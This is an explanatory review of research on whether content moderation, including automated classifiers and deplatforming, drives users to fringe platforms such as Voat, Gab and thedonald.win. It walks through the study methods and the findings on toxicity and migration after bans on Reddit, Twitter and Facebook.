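# Does automated moderation push users to other platforms and worsen the information ecosystem?

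## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Every large social platform moderates content, meaning that it sets and enforces rules for what people may post, and software does more of this work each year. Critics say moderation backfires because people who lose their posts, accounts or communities move to sites with looser rules, grow more extreme among the users they find there, and stop sharing a common set of facts with everyone else. They add that automation speeds this up. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), which compares conservative discussion on Truth Social and Reddit, has a more cautious version of the claim: migration to permissive platforms "may intensify ideological homogeneity and grievance-oriented discourse".

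The argument combines several claims that could be true or false independently. Separating them requires some background on what platforms do to their users, how the moderation software works and where people go when they leave.

### What a platform can do to a post, a person or a community

Removing a post is the most familiar measure, but platforms have dozens of others. The table lists measures roughly from mild to severe. Some of its cases come from Reddit, a site made up of user-run communities whose names begin with "r/".

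| Measure | What it does | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Attaches a warning or fact-check to a post, or puts a warning screen in front of it | Twitter's notices on rule-breaking posts by politicians that it chose to leave up |
| Reduced visibility | Leaves the post up but ranks it lower, recommends it less or drops it from search | YouTube and "borderline" videos, from 2019 |
| Post removal | Deletes a single item | YouTube and terrorist videos |
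| Suspension | Locks an account, or its right to post, for a time | YouTube's seven-day freeze on uploads after a strike |
| Account ban | Closes an account for good | Twitter and Donald Trump, January 2021 |
| Community quarantine | Keeps a community open but hides it from search and puts a warning at the entrance | Reddit and r/The_Donald, June 2019 |
| Community ban | Closes a whole community | Reddit and r/FatPeopleHate, 2015 |
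| Loss of hosting | Takes a whole site offline, because the company that runs its servers ends the contract | Amazon Web Services and Parler, January 2021 |

"Deplatforming" covers permanent removals, namely account bans, community bans and the loss of hosting. These removals can still be reversed, as when Twitter restored Trump's account in November 2022.

The famous bans are a tiny part of all moderation. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons for each restriction and to send a copy to a public database, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million such statements from eight platforms for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. The eight do not include Reddit, where much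 of the research on bans was done. The database also cannot show whether moderation drives people away, because a statement contains neither the post nor the user's identity, so nobody can use it to trace a person from a removal on Facebook to a new account on Gab.

Users do not always know that a platform has acted against them. In *An end to shadow banning?*, Leerssen points out that people can see a removal or suspension but may not notice demotion in a feed or delisting from search, hidden measures popularly called "shadow banning." European law now requires platforms to explain such measures too. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lists "demoting content" alongside removal. Users who never learn of a measure have no particular reason to leave over it, although those who see their audience shrink may guess the cause and leave anyway.

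### How automated moderation works

The first tools were simple spam filters and lists of forbidden words. File matching came next, with software computing a short fingerprint (a "hash") from an image or video and comparing it with the fingerprints of files that people have already judged illegal or forbidden. YouTube introduced such a system for copyright in 2007, and Microsoft introduced PhotoDNA for images of child sexual abuse in 2009. Matching finds copies and near-copies of known material but cannot assess anything new.

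A classifier is a machine-learning model that has learned from labelled examples to sort posts into categories. For each new post, it returns a degree of confidence that the post breaks a rule, and the platform sets the threshold for acting on it. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes a common arrangement for hate speech, in which posts above a lower threshold go to a human reviewer and the software automatically removes only those above a very high one. Raising the threshold reduces the number of permitted posts removed by mistake but leaves more rule-breaking posts up. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the company's filters would require much higher confidence before taking anything down.

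Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can check a post directly against a platform's written policy. The platform can then change what the model enforces by rewording the policy, without gathering and labeling thousands of new examples. Meta first used such models for a second opinion before it acted on some posts. By June 2026, it aimed to have them handle more than 90% of review for certain formats by the end of that year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

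"Automated" can mean that a machine found a post, that a machine judged it, or both. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a short history from the digital-rights group EFF, recall Zuckerberg telling US senators in 2018 that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. A person can still decide what happens to a flagged post, but there has been less and less room for that since the 2020 pandemic, when platforms temporarily lost much of their human workforce and relied on software instead. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, cites Meta employees who say some teams now have two-thirds or half of their former staff. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional.

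### Where people go: a short history of fringe platforms

A fringe platform, also commonly called "alt-tech", is a social site that has laxer rules than the large ones and is popular with banned or extreme users. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) describes these sites as structural clones of mainstream platforms with more permissive policies, and the early ones fit the description well. Voat, now defunct, copied Reddit's format and took in people from communities that Reddit closed from 2015 on. Gab (2016) and Parler (2018) were substitutes for Twitter, and BitChute (2017) was one for YouTube.

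Gab drew wide attention in October 2018, when it emerged that the gunman who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue had posted on the site just beforehand that he was about to act. Its hosting provider and several payment companies dropped it, and it briefly went offline. The next surge came after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Twitter banned Trump along with some 70,000 accounts linked to the attack and to QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement. Parler, already popular with Trump supporters, lost its hosting within days and came back on a new host in mid-February. Gettr opened that summer, and Trump's own Truth Social opened in February 2022. By then the market was crowded, and sites that complained of censorship by Twitter did most of their advertising there.

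Dividing the sites in this history into strict and lax ones is only partly accurate. Truth Social opened with terms of service that forbade users to disparage the site. Telegram and Discord, which extremists also adopted, are general-purpose services with many ordinary users. People also move for reasons other than bans. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* cites the departures from Twitter to Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads, which uncertainty about how the site was run could have prompted even if the people leaving had not been moderated.

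The gap in rules between mainstream and alternative platforms has also narrowed. Twitter restored many banned accounts after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and in January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its policies on hate speech and misinformation. Most of the evidence on migration dates from 2015 to 2022, when the gap was wider.

### Five links

For the critics to be right, all of the following would have to hold.

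1. Moderation makes people leave. They might do something else: obey the rules, carry on in another corner of the same platform, or go quiet. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) finds in earlier research no single response to moderation but a mixture of departure, relocation, fragmentation and reorganization.

2. The people who leave go to laxer platforms. Migration has two parts, using the old site less (non-use) and taking up a new one (new use), and either can happen alone. Someone can quit Reddit and go nowhere, or open a Gab account and keep tweeting. Talk is a poor guide here, because a community that loudly announces its exodus may not go.

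3. They become more extreme on the new site. This is a claim about change within a person. If a site merely gathers people who already held extreme views, it has concentrated extremism without creating any.

4. The harm done on the new site exceeds the harm prevented on the old one.

5. Automation makes all of this worse.

Banning a community can reduce total abuse even if the members who move elsewhere become more abusive. Suppose, as an invented example, that a platform bans a community of 10,000 members who each write ten abusive posts a month, or 100,000 in all. If 1,500 of them move to a fringe site and write twenty abusive posts a month each, while the rest write none, the total falls to 30,000. For the overall harm to grow, more than 5,000 members would have to move and double their output, or, if only 1,500 moved, each abusive post on the fringe site would have to do more than three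 times the damage of one on the old site.

That second possibility is serious because a threat that nobody reports, in a place where nobody objects, may be more dangerous than the same threat on Reddit. But far fewer outsiders see it there, and the people it targets may never come across it. A count of posts also leaves out harms such as offline violence, or damage to what some writers call epistemic security, a society's ability to produce and share reliable information and use it to make decisions. How to weigh these effects is partly a question of values, which a study can inform but not answer.

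Automated moderation could make users more or less likely to leave. Software acts on far more people than human staff could, mistakenly punishes some who broke no rule, and may leave them with nobody to complain to, all of which could cause resentment. But losing one post matters much less to a user than losing a community with all her friends in it, and a small automatic removal gives people no reason to rally. Even if the critics are right about publicized bans decided by executives, they may be wrong about millions of small automated decisions.

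The claim also doesn't distinguish between banned users, their followers and bystanders, who were neither banned nor following anyone who was. Followers keep their own accounts and may follow a banned celebrity to another platform, find somebody else to follow or lose interest. Some bystanders remain on the old platform, while others were already on the new one. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* describes Voat's communities for gaming, humour and technology, whose members had joined for reasons unrelated to any ban and then found themselves sharing the site with users arriving from Reddit. A ban could harden the people it hits while calming the audience they leave behind, so a finding about one group is weak evidence about the others.

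### How researchers test the links

Platforms do not choose at random whom to ban, so researchers seldom have anything like a clinical trial and instead approximate one from records. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the approach with a dataset of 25 interventions on Reddit between 2015 and 2023, with some follow-up on Voat. It sorts each affected user's messages by time (three months before the intervention and three months after) and by place (inside the community that Reddit acted on, or elsewhere). Researchers can observe a quarantined community throughout, but a ban removes the community, so they can only compare what the same people do elsewhere before and after.

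Cerulli and colleagues keep only users who had posted at least ten messages in the community during the preceding three months, which is sensible because it limits the sample to people the measure really affected. But this kind of data misses readers who never post, and researchers usually can't follow a person who picks a new username on a new site.

The simplest comparison is before against after. In an interrupted time series, the researcher measures something every day or week, such as the number of abusive posts, fits a trend to the period before the ban, and extends that trend as an estimate of what would have happened without it. In its basic form the model is

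y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − t₀)

where t is time, t₀ is the date of the ban and D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The old trend is b. A sudden jump at the ban shows up in c, and a lasting change of direction in d. The weakness is that anything else that happened in the same week lands in c as well. For the bans of January 2021 this is a severe problem, because the attack on the Capitol had just changed what everyone was talking about.

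Difference-in-differences deals with this by adding a comparison group that the measure did not affect. Suppose members of a banned community go from 8 abusive words per thousand to 5, while members of a similar community that was not banned go from 8 to 7. The first group fell by 3, but 1 of those 3 would probably have happened anyway, which leaves an effect of 2. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, which nobody can check directly. The method also fails if the ban affected the comparison group, for instance because its members saw the ban and began to watch their language.

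Comparisons between sites are subject to a selection effect. Suppose a community has ninety mild users, whose messages a classifier rates at 0.1 for rudeness, and ten harsh ones, whose messages it rates at 0.6. The average across users is 0.15. If only the harsh ten move after a ban, the average at the new site is 0.6, four times as high, though nobody has changed. Following the same individuals from one site to the other avoids this problem, but the people who choose to move may already have been getting harsher and would have continued to do so without the ban.

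Ratings like these, called toxicity scores, are the most common measure in this research. Many researchers have used Perspective, a free tool from Google, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that a reader would find a comment rude or disrespectful. It can rate millions of messages consistently, but it measures tone, so a courteous essay in favour of expelling a minority can score low while friends swearing about a football match score high. A rise in someone's score after a move may mean that they have become more hateful, or only that they have joined a site where swearing is common. Perspective is also a classifier and shares the general failings of classifiers, including the higher error rates that Kayyali describes for hate speech and reclaimed slang outside the United States and Europe. Some researchers therefore add other measures, such as a group's private vocabulary,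 or the reliability and political slant of the news sources its members link to.

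## What does removal achieve on the platform that carries it out?

Most of what researchers know about removal comes from famous bans. Platforms release removal data only in aggregate, as *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) points out, so outsiders usually have to infer the effects of a ban with a known date from public posts. In nearly all of these cases, people connected to the banned community or celebrity posted less abuse on that platform afterwards. The size of the drop depends heavily on what the researchers counted, and a minority of users became more abusive.

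### Closing a community

In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with more than 150,000 subscribers that ridiculed overweight people. Later that summer it closed r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000. In *You Can’t Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) identified words that set the two forums apart from the rest of Reddit and dropped those whose usual meaning isn't hateful. They tracked the remaining words, 18 for the first forum and 23 for the second, in members' posts throughout 2015. They paired each member with a user of similar account age, posting volume and vote score who posted in forums members also visited.

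About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit after the ban, compared with 10% of their counterparts. For r/CoonTown the difference was smaller (19% against 16%), but 21% of its members deleted their accounts, against 13% of their counterparts. Those who stayed posted about as often as their counterparts and used far fewer of the hateful words than before. The gap between members and counterparts in their use of these words shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown.

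Those two percentages overstate how much people changed. The count before the ban includes posts in the banned forums, so closing them would by itself have produced much of the drop. Someone who was hateful in r/fatpeoplehate and discussed only video games elsewhere would show a 100% drop without changing what they posted elsewhere.

Members of the banned forums did not carry the abuse to the rest of Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues identified 1,201 forums where former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting, and 275 for r/CoonTown. The ban did not significantly change the use of hateful words in either set, among newcomers or people already there. Reddit helped by closing copycat forums before they could grow, and moderators elsewhere may have enforced their rules more strictly for fear that their forums would be banned too. However, the word lists came from the banned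 forums, so the study would have missed members who switched to different insults. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (Saleem and Ruths, 2018), a separate study of the r/fatpeoplehate ban, also found that members commented less and that more of them stopped altogether.

Reddit acted on a much larger scale on June 29, 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. It changed its rules to forbid hateful content and closed about 2,000 communities in what is now known as the Great Ban. They included r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump's supporters, and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse. Reddit did not suspend the members, so researchers could track their later activity on the site.

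*The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) avoided the counting problem of the 2015 study by looking only at comments outside the closed forums, for seven months before and after the ban. It followed 16,828 people who had commented every month from December 2019 to March 2020 in at least one of the 15 most popular banned communities. Among those who stayed on Reddit, toxicity scores fell by 6.6%. The team's second paper, *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024), repeated the analysis with a comparison group drawn from three large general forums, r/AskReddit, r/politics and r/worldnews, and put the fall at 4.1%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average went from 0.147 to 0.141, a change few Reddit readers would notice.

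The measured effect is larger for slurs than for rudeness. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) used nearly all public Reddit comments from 2020 and a dictionary of slurs. Outside the closed forums, former members used about 20% fewer slurs after the ban. The result held when they compared former members with other people commenting under the same post, and even in the same thread. Stricter moderation of particular forums therefore cannot explain the drop, since it would have affected everyone in the thread.

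The two findings are compatible because toxicity scores respond strongly to swearing, which is common and which Reddit had not set out to reduce. Di Lizia and Shevchenko mention two insults to politicians that score 0.99 out of 1 although neither contains hate speech. They also suggest that slurs became rarer because people who had picked up the language of the closed forums were no longer seeing it. The decline took about ten weeks to level off, which fits a fading habit better than sudden fear.

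The Great Ban studies disagree about whether people left Reddit. Cima and colleagues found that 15.6% of the members they followed posted nothing on Reddit in the seven months after the ban, against about 2% of the comparison group. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no extra departures. In their data, the most committed members wrote 5 to 10% more comments in the rest of Reddit, and the increase came from members of left-wing forums.

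Much of this conflict probably comes from different definitions of a member. Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted all 189,000 people who commented at least once in a banned forum between January and March 2020. Most casual visitors would leave Reddit at the usual rate, which could hide a departure of committed members. Cima and colleagues counted only regulars, but they compared them with users of three very large forums, and those users hardly ever quit. Their method also attributes the departure of anyone who stopped commenting in the weeks before the ban to the ban itself. Their gap of about 14 percentage points is therefore probably too large.

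### Banning people

Critics of celebrity bans often predict a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction on three people whom Twitter banned between 2016 and 2018: the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, the far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos and the comedian Owen Benjamin, who promoted antisemitic conspiracy theories. They collected 49 million tweets from the six months before and the six months after each ban.

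Tweets about the three men fell by 87%, 90% and 98% after their bans, according to an interrupted time series. But each ban followed a public scandal that had already increased the number of tweets, including some demanding the ban. Jhaver and colleagues therefore also compared each man with a similar right-wing account that Twitter had not banned. In this comparison, the drops were between 64% and 81%, still far from the increase in attention known as the Streisand effect. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and Cluet i Martinell (2024) later found that both temporary and permanent bans reduce online attention to influencers.

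The evidence on the men's ideas is weaker. Jhaver and colleagues tracked 20 words and hashtags associated with them, and most became rarer, but a few appear to have spread. Their model estimates a 90% increase for the QAnon hashtag #qanon8chan, yet the average number of tweets using it fell from 159 a day to 58. Its use was already declining before Jones's ban, and the 90% is relative to a continuation of that decline, so it means only that use fell more slowly than the earlier trend implied.

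Among the three men's supporters, the median user also tweeted between 9% and 19% less after the ban. Median scores for severe toxicity fell by 1% among Jones's supporters, 4% among Benjamin's and 12.5% among Yiannopoulos's. Jhaver and colleagues had no comparison group for the supporters, so the evidence for these changes is weaker than the evidence for the loss of attention.

Twitter's removal of some 70,000 accounts in January 2021 was far larger. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues studied it in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (*Nature*, 2024), using a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Less misinformation circulated afterwards, and the fall extended beyond the removed accounts to their followers. The number of people in the panel sharing QAnon material was about 650 before the removal and about 200 two weeks later.

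The attack on the Capitol could have caused much of this decline even if Twitter had not acted. False claims of a stolen election had been building toward January 6, when Congress was to certify the result. Once Congress had done so, people had less reason to repeat the claims, and the violence may have embarrassed or frightened some who had been repeating them.

McCabe and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They left out January 6 to 12 and compared the periods before and after, which excludes the immediate uproar. They also compared users who had followed the removed accounts with users who had not, separately for people who tweeted a lot, moderately or little. This difference-in-differences cancels out any effect the attack had on both groups equally, but people who followed QAnon accounts very likely reacted to it differently from people who did not. McCabe and colleagues conclude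 that the removals reduced misinformation but that the timing prevents them from saying by how much.

They also found that many people who had spread misinformation left Twitter without being removed. Some may have gone to alternatives such as Gab, but a panel of Twitter users cannot show whether they did. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that content from the community around Trump's account dropped sharply after the removals, then partly recovered.

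Meta's removals on Facebook come closer to a clean test because they happened at different times. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examined six operations against hate organizations in 2020. In each one, Meta removed several hundred core members at once so that nobody remained to regroup the rest. Human investigators chose the targets, and the timing depended on when they had gathered enough evidence, not on changes in the audience's behavior. Audiences that had not yet lost their organizers could therefore serve as a comparison for those that had. The George Floyd protests brought a surge of hateful content during the study, but unlike the shock of January 6, it reached all the audiences at the same time.

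The two researchers followed 26,359 people who had seen or interacted with the removed members' posts. Before the operations, these people saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day, as judged by Facebook's own classifier. Afterwards they saw nearly half a post fewer a day, a fall of about a tenth. They still saw less hate when the count excluded the removed members' own posts. They also wrote slightly fewer hateful posts, but they wrote less overall, and the hateful share of what they wrote did not change.

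Both authors work at Meta, so they had records of what people saw as well as what they wrote, which almost no outside researcher has. But Meta, which has an interest in showing that its removals work, also supplied the data, the classifier and the analysts. It has not released the individual records, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The paper does report an unwelcome result, a backlash among the organizations' closest followers, which counts in its favor.

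### The users who get worse

The backlash on Facebook came from the quarter of the audience that had viewed the removed members' posts most. In the first weeks, these people saw and wrote more hateful content and interacted more with one another, while people on the edges of the audience decreased on all three measures. Within two months, the most frequent viewers had also dropped below the level expected without the removals. Thomas and Wahedi could study only six operations, and the early backlash disappears under one of the alternative statistical models they tried, so its size is uncertain.

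On Reddit, Cima and colleagues found that about 5% of the members who stayed after the Great Ban, or some 700 people, increased their toxicity score by more than 0.1. The average before the ban was about 0.14, so the researchers describe these users as more than 70% more toxic. These users were spread across nearly all of the 15 communities.

Some of these increases in toxicity would have happened without a ban, because individual scores vary, especially for people who comment rarely. The scale also stops at zero, so a person at 0.14 can rise by 0.25 but cannot fall by that much, and increases are bound to outnumber decreases among the largest changes. Still, the standard deviation of scores, a measure of how widely individuals differ, rose more among former members (from 0.083 to 0.101) than in the comparison group (from 0.067 to 0.073). The ban probably did make some people more toxic,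 though fewer than the full 5%. Most of those who became much more toxic did not comment more than before or attract more replies, which limited the damage.

An average over seven months of comments cannot show whether this anger faded, as it did on Facebook, because an outburst in July that was over by September would look the same as a mild but lasting deterioration.

Alex Jones's supporters also changed in different ways after his ban. Of the 2,935 whom Jhaver and colleagues followed, 1,234 tweeted significantly less and 934 significantly more. Far fewer changed their tone, with 172 becoming milder and 87 harsher. We can't tell how many would have changed without the ban.

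The averages already include these people, so the overall improvement happened despite them. But a woman whom one user harasses across Reddit gains nothing from thousands of others being slightly more polite. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) concludes from the uneven results that platforms should fit their measures to the kind of user. Facebook's experience suggests starting with a banned group's closest followers and watching them for the first two months after the ban.

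### What a platform's own data leave out

The selection effect also affects the old platform. Members who left Reddit around the time of the Great Ban had an average toxicity score of 0.167 beforehand, compared with 0.147 for those who stayed, so their departure alone lowered the average. Tracking the same individuals avoids this problem but gives no information about those who left.

An account can go silent without its owner leaving the platform, as Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge. Jhaver and colleagues collected their data many months after the bans and could include only supporters whose accounts Twitter had not banned by then. This may have excluded some of the angriest supporters.

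Posts are also a poor guide to what people believe. Someone who stops using slurs may have changed their mind, may fear punishment or may be saying the same things in a private group. Di Lizia and Shevchenko think fear is an unlikely explanation because Reddit had punished forums, not individuals, but they could not observe private conversations or other sites. Research on political views is also unsettled, and *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* describes earlier findings on the effectiveness of deplatforming as inconsistent.

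Thomas and Wahedi try to infer from Facebook data what happened elsewhere. They argue that if the closest followers had had another place to meet the removed organizers, they would have become less active on Facebook at once. Instead, they became more active. But a person can complain loudly on Facebook while joining the organization's channel on Telegram, so the increase does not show that followers had no other place to meet the organizers.

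Chandrasekharan and colleagues wrote that Reddit had made its banned users "someone else's problem" and had probably not made the internet as a whole safer or less hateful, but their measurements covered only Reddit.

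## What happens to banned communities that move elsewhere?

To find out whether Reddit's bans had only moved users elsewhere, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) followed two communities from Reddit to their own websites in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* Both communities lost most of their members in the move. Those who moved had been unusually active on Reddit, and in one community they became clearly more abusive.

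### Two communities that built their own sites

r/The_Donald had years to prepare. Its members were already discussing a move in 2017, and after Reddit quarantined the forum in June 2019, its moderators built a backup site, thedonald.win, and advertised it at the top of the forum. In February 2020 Reddit removed several of the moderators and stopped most members from posting. The formal ban came only in June, but the researchers date the move from February.

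r/Incels was a forum for men who call themselves "involuntary celibates" and believe that their looks doom them to rejection. Reddit banned it in November 2017, two weeks after quarantining it. One of its core members then set up incels.co, and others organized the move through Discord.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected everything posted in the forums in the 120 days before each cutoff and on the new sites in the 120 days after it, more than 6 million posts. They fitted an interrupted time series to the daily figures to measure the sudden change at the cutoff. They left out the 15 days on either side because a rush to open accounts distorted the counts. The table shows how much each daily figure fell.

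| Daily figure | r/The_Donald, as a share of the earlier average | r/The_Donald, as a share of the level at the cutoff | r/Incels, as a share of the earlier average | r/Incels, as a share of the level at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 55% | 54% | 73% | 55% |
| Active users | 65% | 63% | 116% | 81% |
| New usernames | 30% | 36% | 150% | 96% |

The paper reports the drops as shares of the average over the preceding 120 days. Some of the figures for r/Incels exceed 100% because the forum was growing so fast that it stood well above that average by the time of the ban. It is more intuitive to divide the drops by the level the trend had reached on the day of the ban. By that measure, the two communities lost the same share of their posts.

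These numbers measure only the immediate change at the cutoff, and activity on both sites grew afterward. Over the full 120 days, the moves cut the number of people posting far more than the number of posts. On thedonald.win, 38,510 users wrote 2.67 million posts, only 10% fewer than the 2.95 million that 80,002 users had written on r/The_Donald. On incels.co, 2,270 users wrote about 411,000 posts, 15% more than 18,088 users had written on r/Incels. Part of the recovery on thedonald.win came after the killing of George Floyd in late May 2020, and the upward trend disappeared when the researchers excluded the days that followed.

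The average member of each community posted more after the move. To see whether individuals had changed, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for people who kept the same username on Reddit and the new site. They found 8,651 from r/The_Donald, about a fifth of the new site's users, and 286 from r/Incels. These people had been heavy posters on Reddit, averaging 127 posts each in r/The_Donald, against 37 for all members, and 320 in r/Incels, against 20. After the move they typically posted less, by about 43% in the r/The_Donald group and 31% in the r/Incels group. This points to a selection effect, in which the average rose because casual members stayed behind rather than because individuals posted more.

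For the incels, selection cannot fully explain the difference. Even if the 2,270 users of incels.co had written every post in r/Incels, they would have averaged 158 posts each there, compared with 181 on the new site. Some had probably joined r/Incels shortly before the ban and had less time to post there, and others may never have belonged to it. The 286 people with matching names may also differ from the rest.

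Many incels stayed on Reddit because they could move to another forum, r/Braincels. In Cerulli and colleagues' dataset, 7,414 regular members wrote 1.1 million messages in r/Braincels in the three months before Reddit quarantined it in September 2018, about three times as many messages as r/Incels had received in its last four months. Reddit had shut down copycat forums after its 2015 bans, but it let this one outgrow r/Incels.

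### Whether the people who moved became more hostile

The researchers listed words for each community's main targets, such as "leftist" and "antifa" for r/The_Donald and various terms for women and feminism for r/Incels. They then measured what share of the posts containing at least one of these words scored above 0.8 on Perspective's severe toxicity scale. In the Trump community, this share rose by 0.9 percentage points at the move, from roughly 2% to 3%, an increase of 42% over its earlier average. In the incel community, it did not change significantly.

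The jump shrank by about 0.006 points a day, and at that rate roughly three-quarters of it would have gone by the end of the four months. Members also used the target words less often at first, by 44% in the Trump community and 21% among the incels. People on thedonald.win were harsher about their enemies but mentioned them less, so the total amount of abuse may have fallen.

The paper's abstract reports an increase in hostility only for r/The_Donald, but the results for individual users are less reassuring about the incels. Among people with the same username on both sites, the incels used 10% more hostile words after the move, a statistically significant increase. Their toxic posts rose by a similar amount, but that could be due to chance. In the Trump community, the toxic share of posts rose by 32%. Use of "we" rose by 20% and of "they" by 8%, which the researchers treat as signs of a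 stronger division between insiders and outsiders. When the researchers repeated the trend analysis on only these users, the rise in toxicity in the Trump community no longer faded significantly, and hostility and negative emotion among the incels climbed over time.

Because these comparisons follow the same people, the arrival of harsher members cannot explain the increase. But the 32% figure covers only people who wrote at least one toxic post both before and after the move, so it leaves out anyone who started or stopped writing such posts. The first wave of the coronavirus pandemic and a presidential campaign also came in the months after February 2020, and they could have made Trump supporters angrier on any site. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think the loss of Reddit's moderation explains the increase. If so, some members may have been writing what they would have written on Reddit if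 it had allowed them to.

### From Reddit to Voat

Communities that moved to Voat joined a site with its own users and habits. The earliest large test of such migration came in the summer of 2015. Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate and four other forums in June, then dismissed a popular employee in July, which led moderators to shut more than 2,000 forums in protest. In *User Migration in Online Social Networks*, Newell, Jurgens and colleagues (2016) linked accounts with the same uncommon username on Reddit and its alternatives. They found 16,367 Reddit users with an account on Voat. Of these, 56% posted there in a single burst and never returned, 36% kept using both sites, and only 9% posted more on Voat than on Reddit for at least two weeks.

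The linking method could be wrong in as many as four in ten matches. Still, the number of posts on Reddit hardly changed, so even many more departures would have had little effect on posting. In comments and a survey, users named Reddit's many small, specialized forums as a reason to stay. Most of the apparent exodus was people who started using Voat but kept using Reddit.

QAnon supporters were more willing to leave. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared r/fatpeoplehate with r/greatawakening, the largest QAnon forum on Reddit, which Reddit banned in September 2018. They estimated the share of members who abandoned Reddit for Voat as

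share = V × (1 − ρ) / N

where N is the number of people who had posted in the forum in the six months before the ban, V is the number of extra newcomers to the matching Voat forum in the six months after it, and ρ is the proportion of people with the same username on both sites who were still active on Reddit. For r/greatawakening this gives 12,049 × 0.41 / 24,569, or 20%. For r/fatpeoplehate it gives 13,342 × 0.20 / 70,739, or 4%.

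These estimates count every extra newcomer to the Voat forum as someone who moved from Reddit. Some may have been existing Voat users or QAnon supporters from elsewhere, so the 20% figure is probably too high. The share of users who stopped posting on Reddit is firmer evidence of the contrast between the two groups, because measuring it doesn't require guessing who moved to Voat. That share was above 40% for the QAnon forum and about 20% for the other.

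The QAnon community r/greatawakening also kept more of its internal connections than r/fatpeoplehate did. Monti and colleagues counted two people as connected if they had commented under the same post. In r/greatawakening, 16.7% of these pairs reappeared on Voat, far more than when the researchers shuffled users among posts at random. The share for r/fatpeoplehate was 9.4%, no more than chance would produce. Members of r/fatpeoplehate spread into Voat's forums for gaming and technology, while QAnon supporters went to forums that suited their beliefs, and 44% of them posted in Voat's forum for Trump supporters.

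Almost everyone in both groups posted less on Voat than on Reddit. The exception was among QAnon supporters who had left Reddit for good, where the busiest 1% posted more and did much to build up the new forum. Monti and colleagues suggest that a shared story gives people a stronger reason to stay together than a shared target for mockery. They studied only one community of each kind, so they cannot separate this effect from other differences, such as Voat being tiny in 2015 but already having QAnon forums by 2018.

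QAnon also had a leader whom its followers were used to obeying. Papasavva and Mariconti (2023), in *Waiting for Q*, found that nine days after the ban of r/greatawakening, the anonymous figure known as Q posted three messages directing followers to a new Voat forum, v/QRVoat. The forum received more than 2,300 comments a day on average, over twice as many as Voat's existing QAnon forum. When Reddit banned a smaller QAnon forum in March 2018, its members had largely moved to r/greatawakening, also on Reddit.

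Voat ran out of money and closed on December 25, 2020, with four days' notice. Users recommended Poal, an even smaller Reddit copy, and about half of Voat's QAnon users went there. Papasavva and Mariconti conclude that advance warning helps a community move in an orderly way. It probably does, but Voat's closure also differed from a Reddit ban because nobody could stay on the platform. The QAnon community shrank with each move, but on Poal the researchers still found discussion and planning of the attack on the US Capitol, which took place less than two weeks after Voat closed.

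Toxicity scores would have given little warning of this. Monti and colleagues found that the share of toxic messages rose from 28% on Reddit to 36% on Voat among people from r/greatawakening, and from 25% to 35% among people from r/fatpeoplehate, though their classifier counts obscene language as toxic even if it insults nobody. But *Is it a Qoincidence?* (Papasavva, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) found that Voat's main QAnon forum was 16.6% less toxic in 2020 than four of the site's general forums. The forum's members discussed Trump, US politics and how to decode Q's messages, which they could do without toxic language.

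The latest work on Voat suggests that how much people talk about migration is a poor measure of how much migration happens. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, published in September 2026, compares Voat forums in the 90 days before and after Reddit banned their counterparts. Messages rose from 180 to 46,750 in the forum for r/fatpeoplehate, from 3,727 to 36,051 in the one for the QAnon community r/greatawakening, and from 369 to 2,048 in the one for r/CringeAnarchy, which Reddit banned in April 2019. But the share of messages about moving between the sites fell from 3.8% to 0.6% in the r/fatpeoplehate forum and from 6.3% to 0.8% in the r/CringeAnarchy forum, and it barely changed in the r/greatawakening forum.

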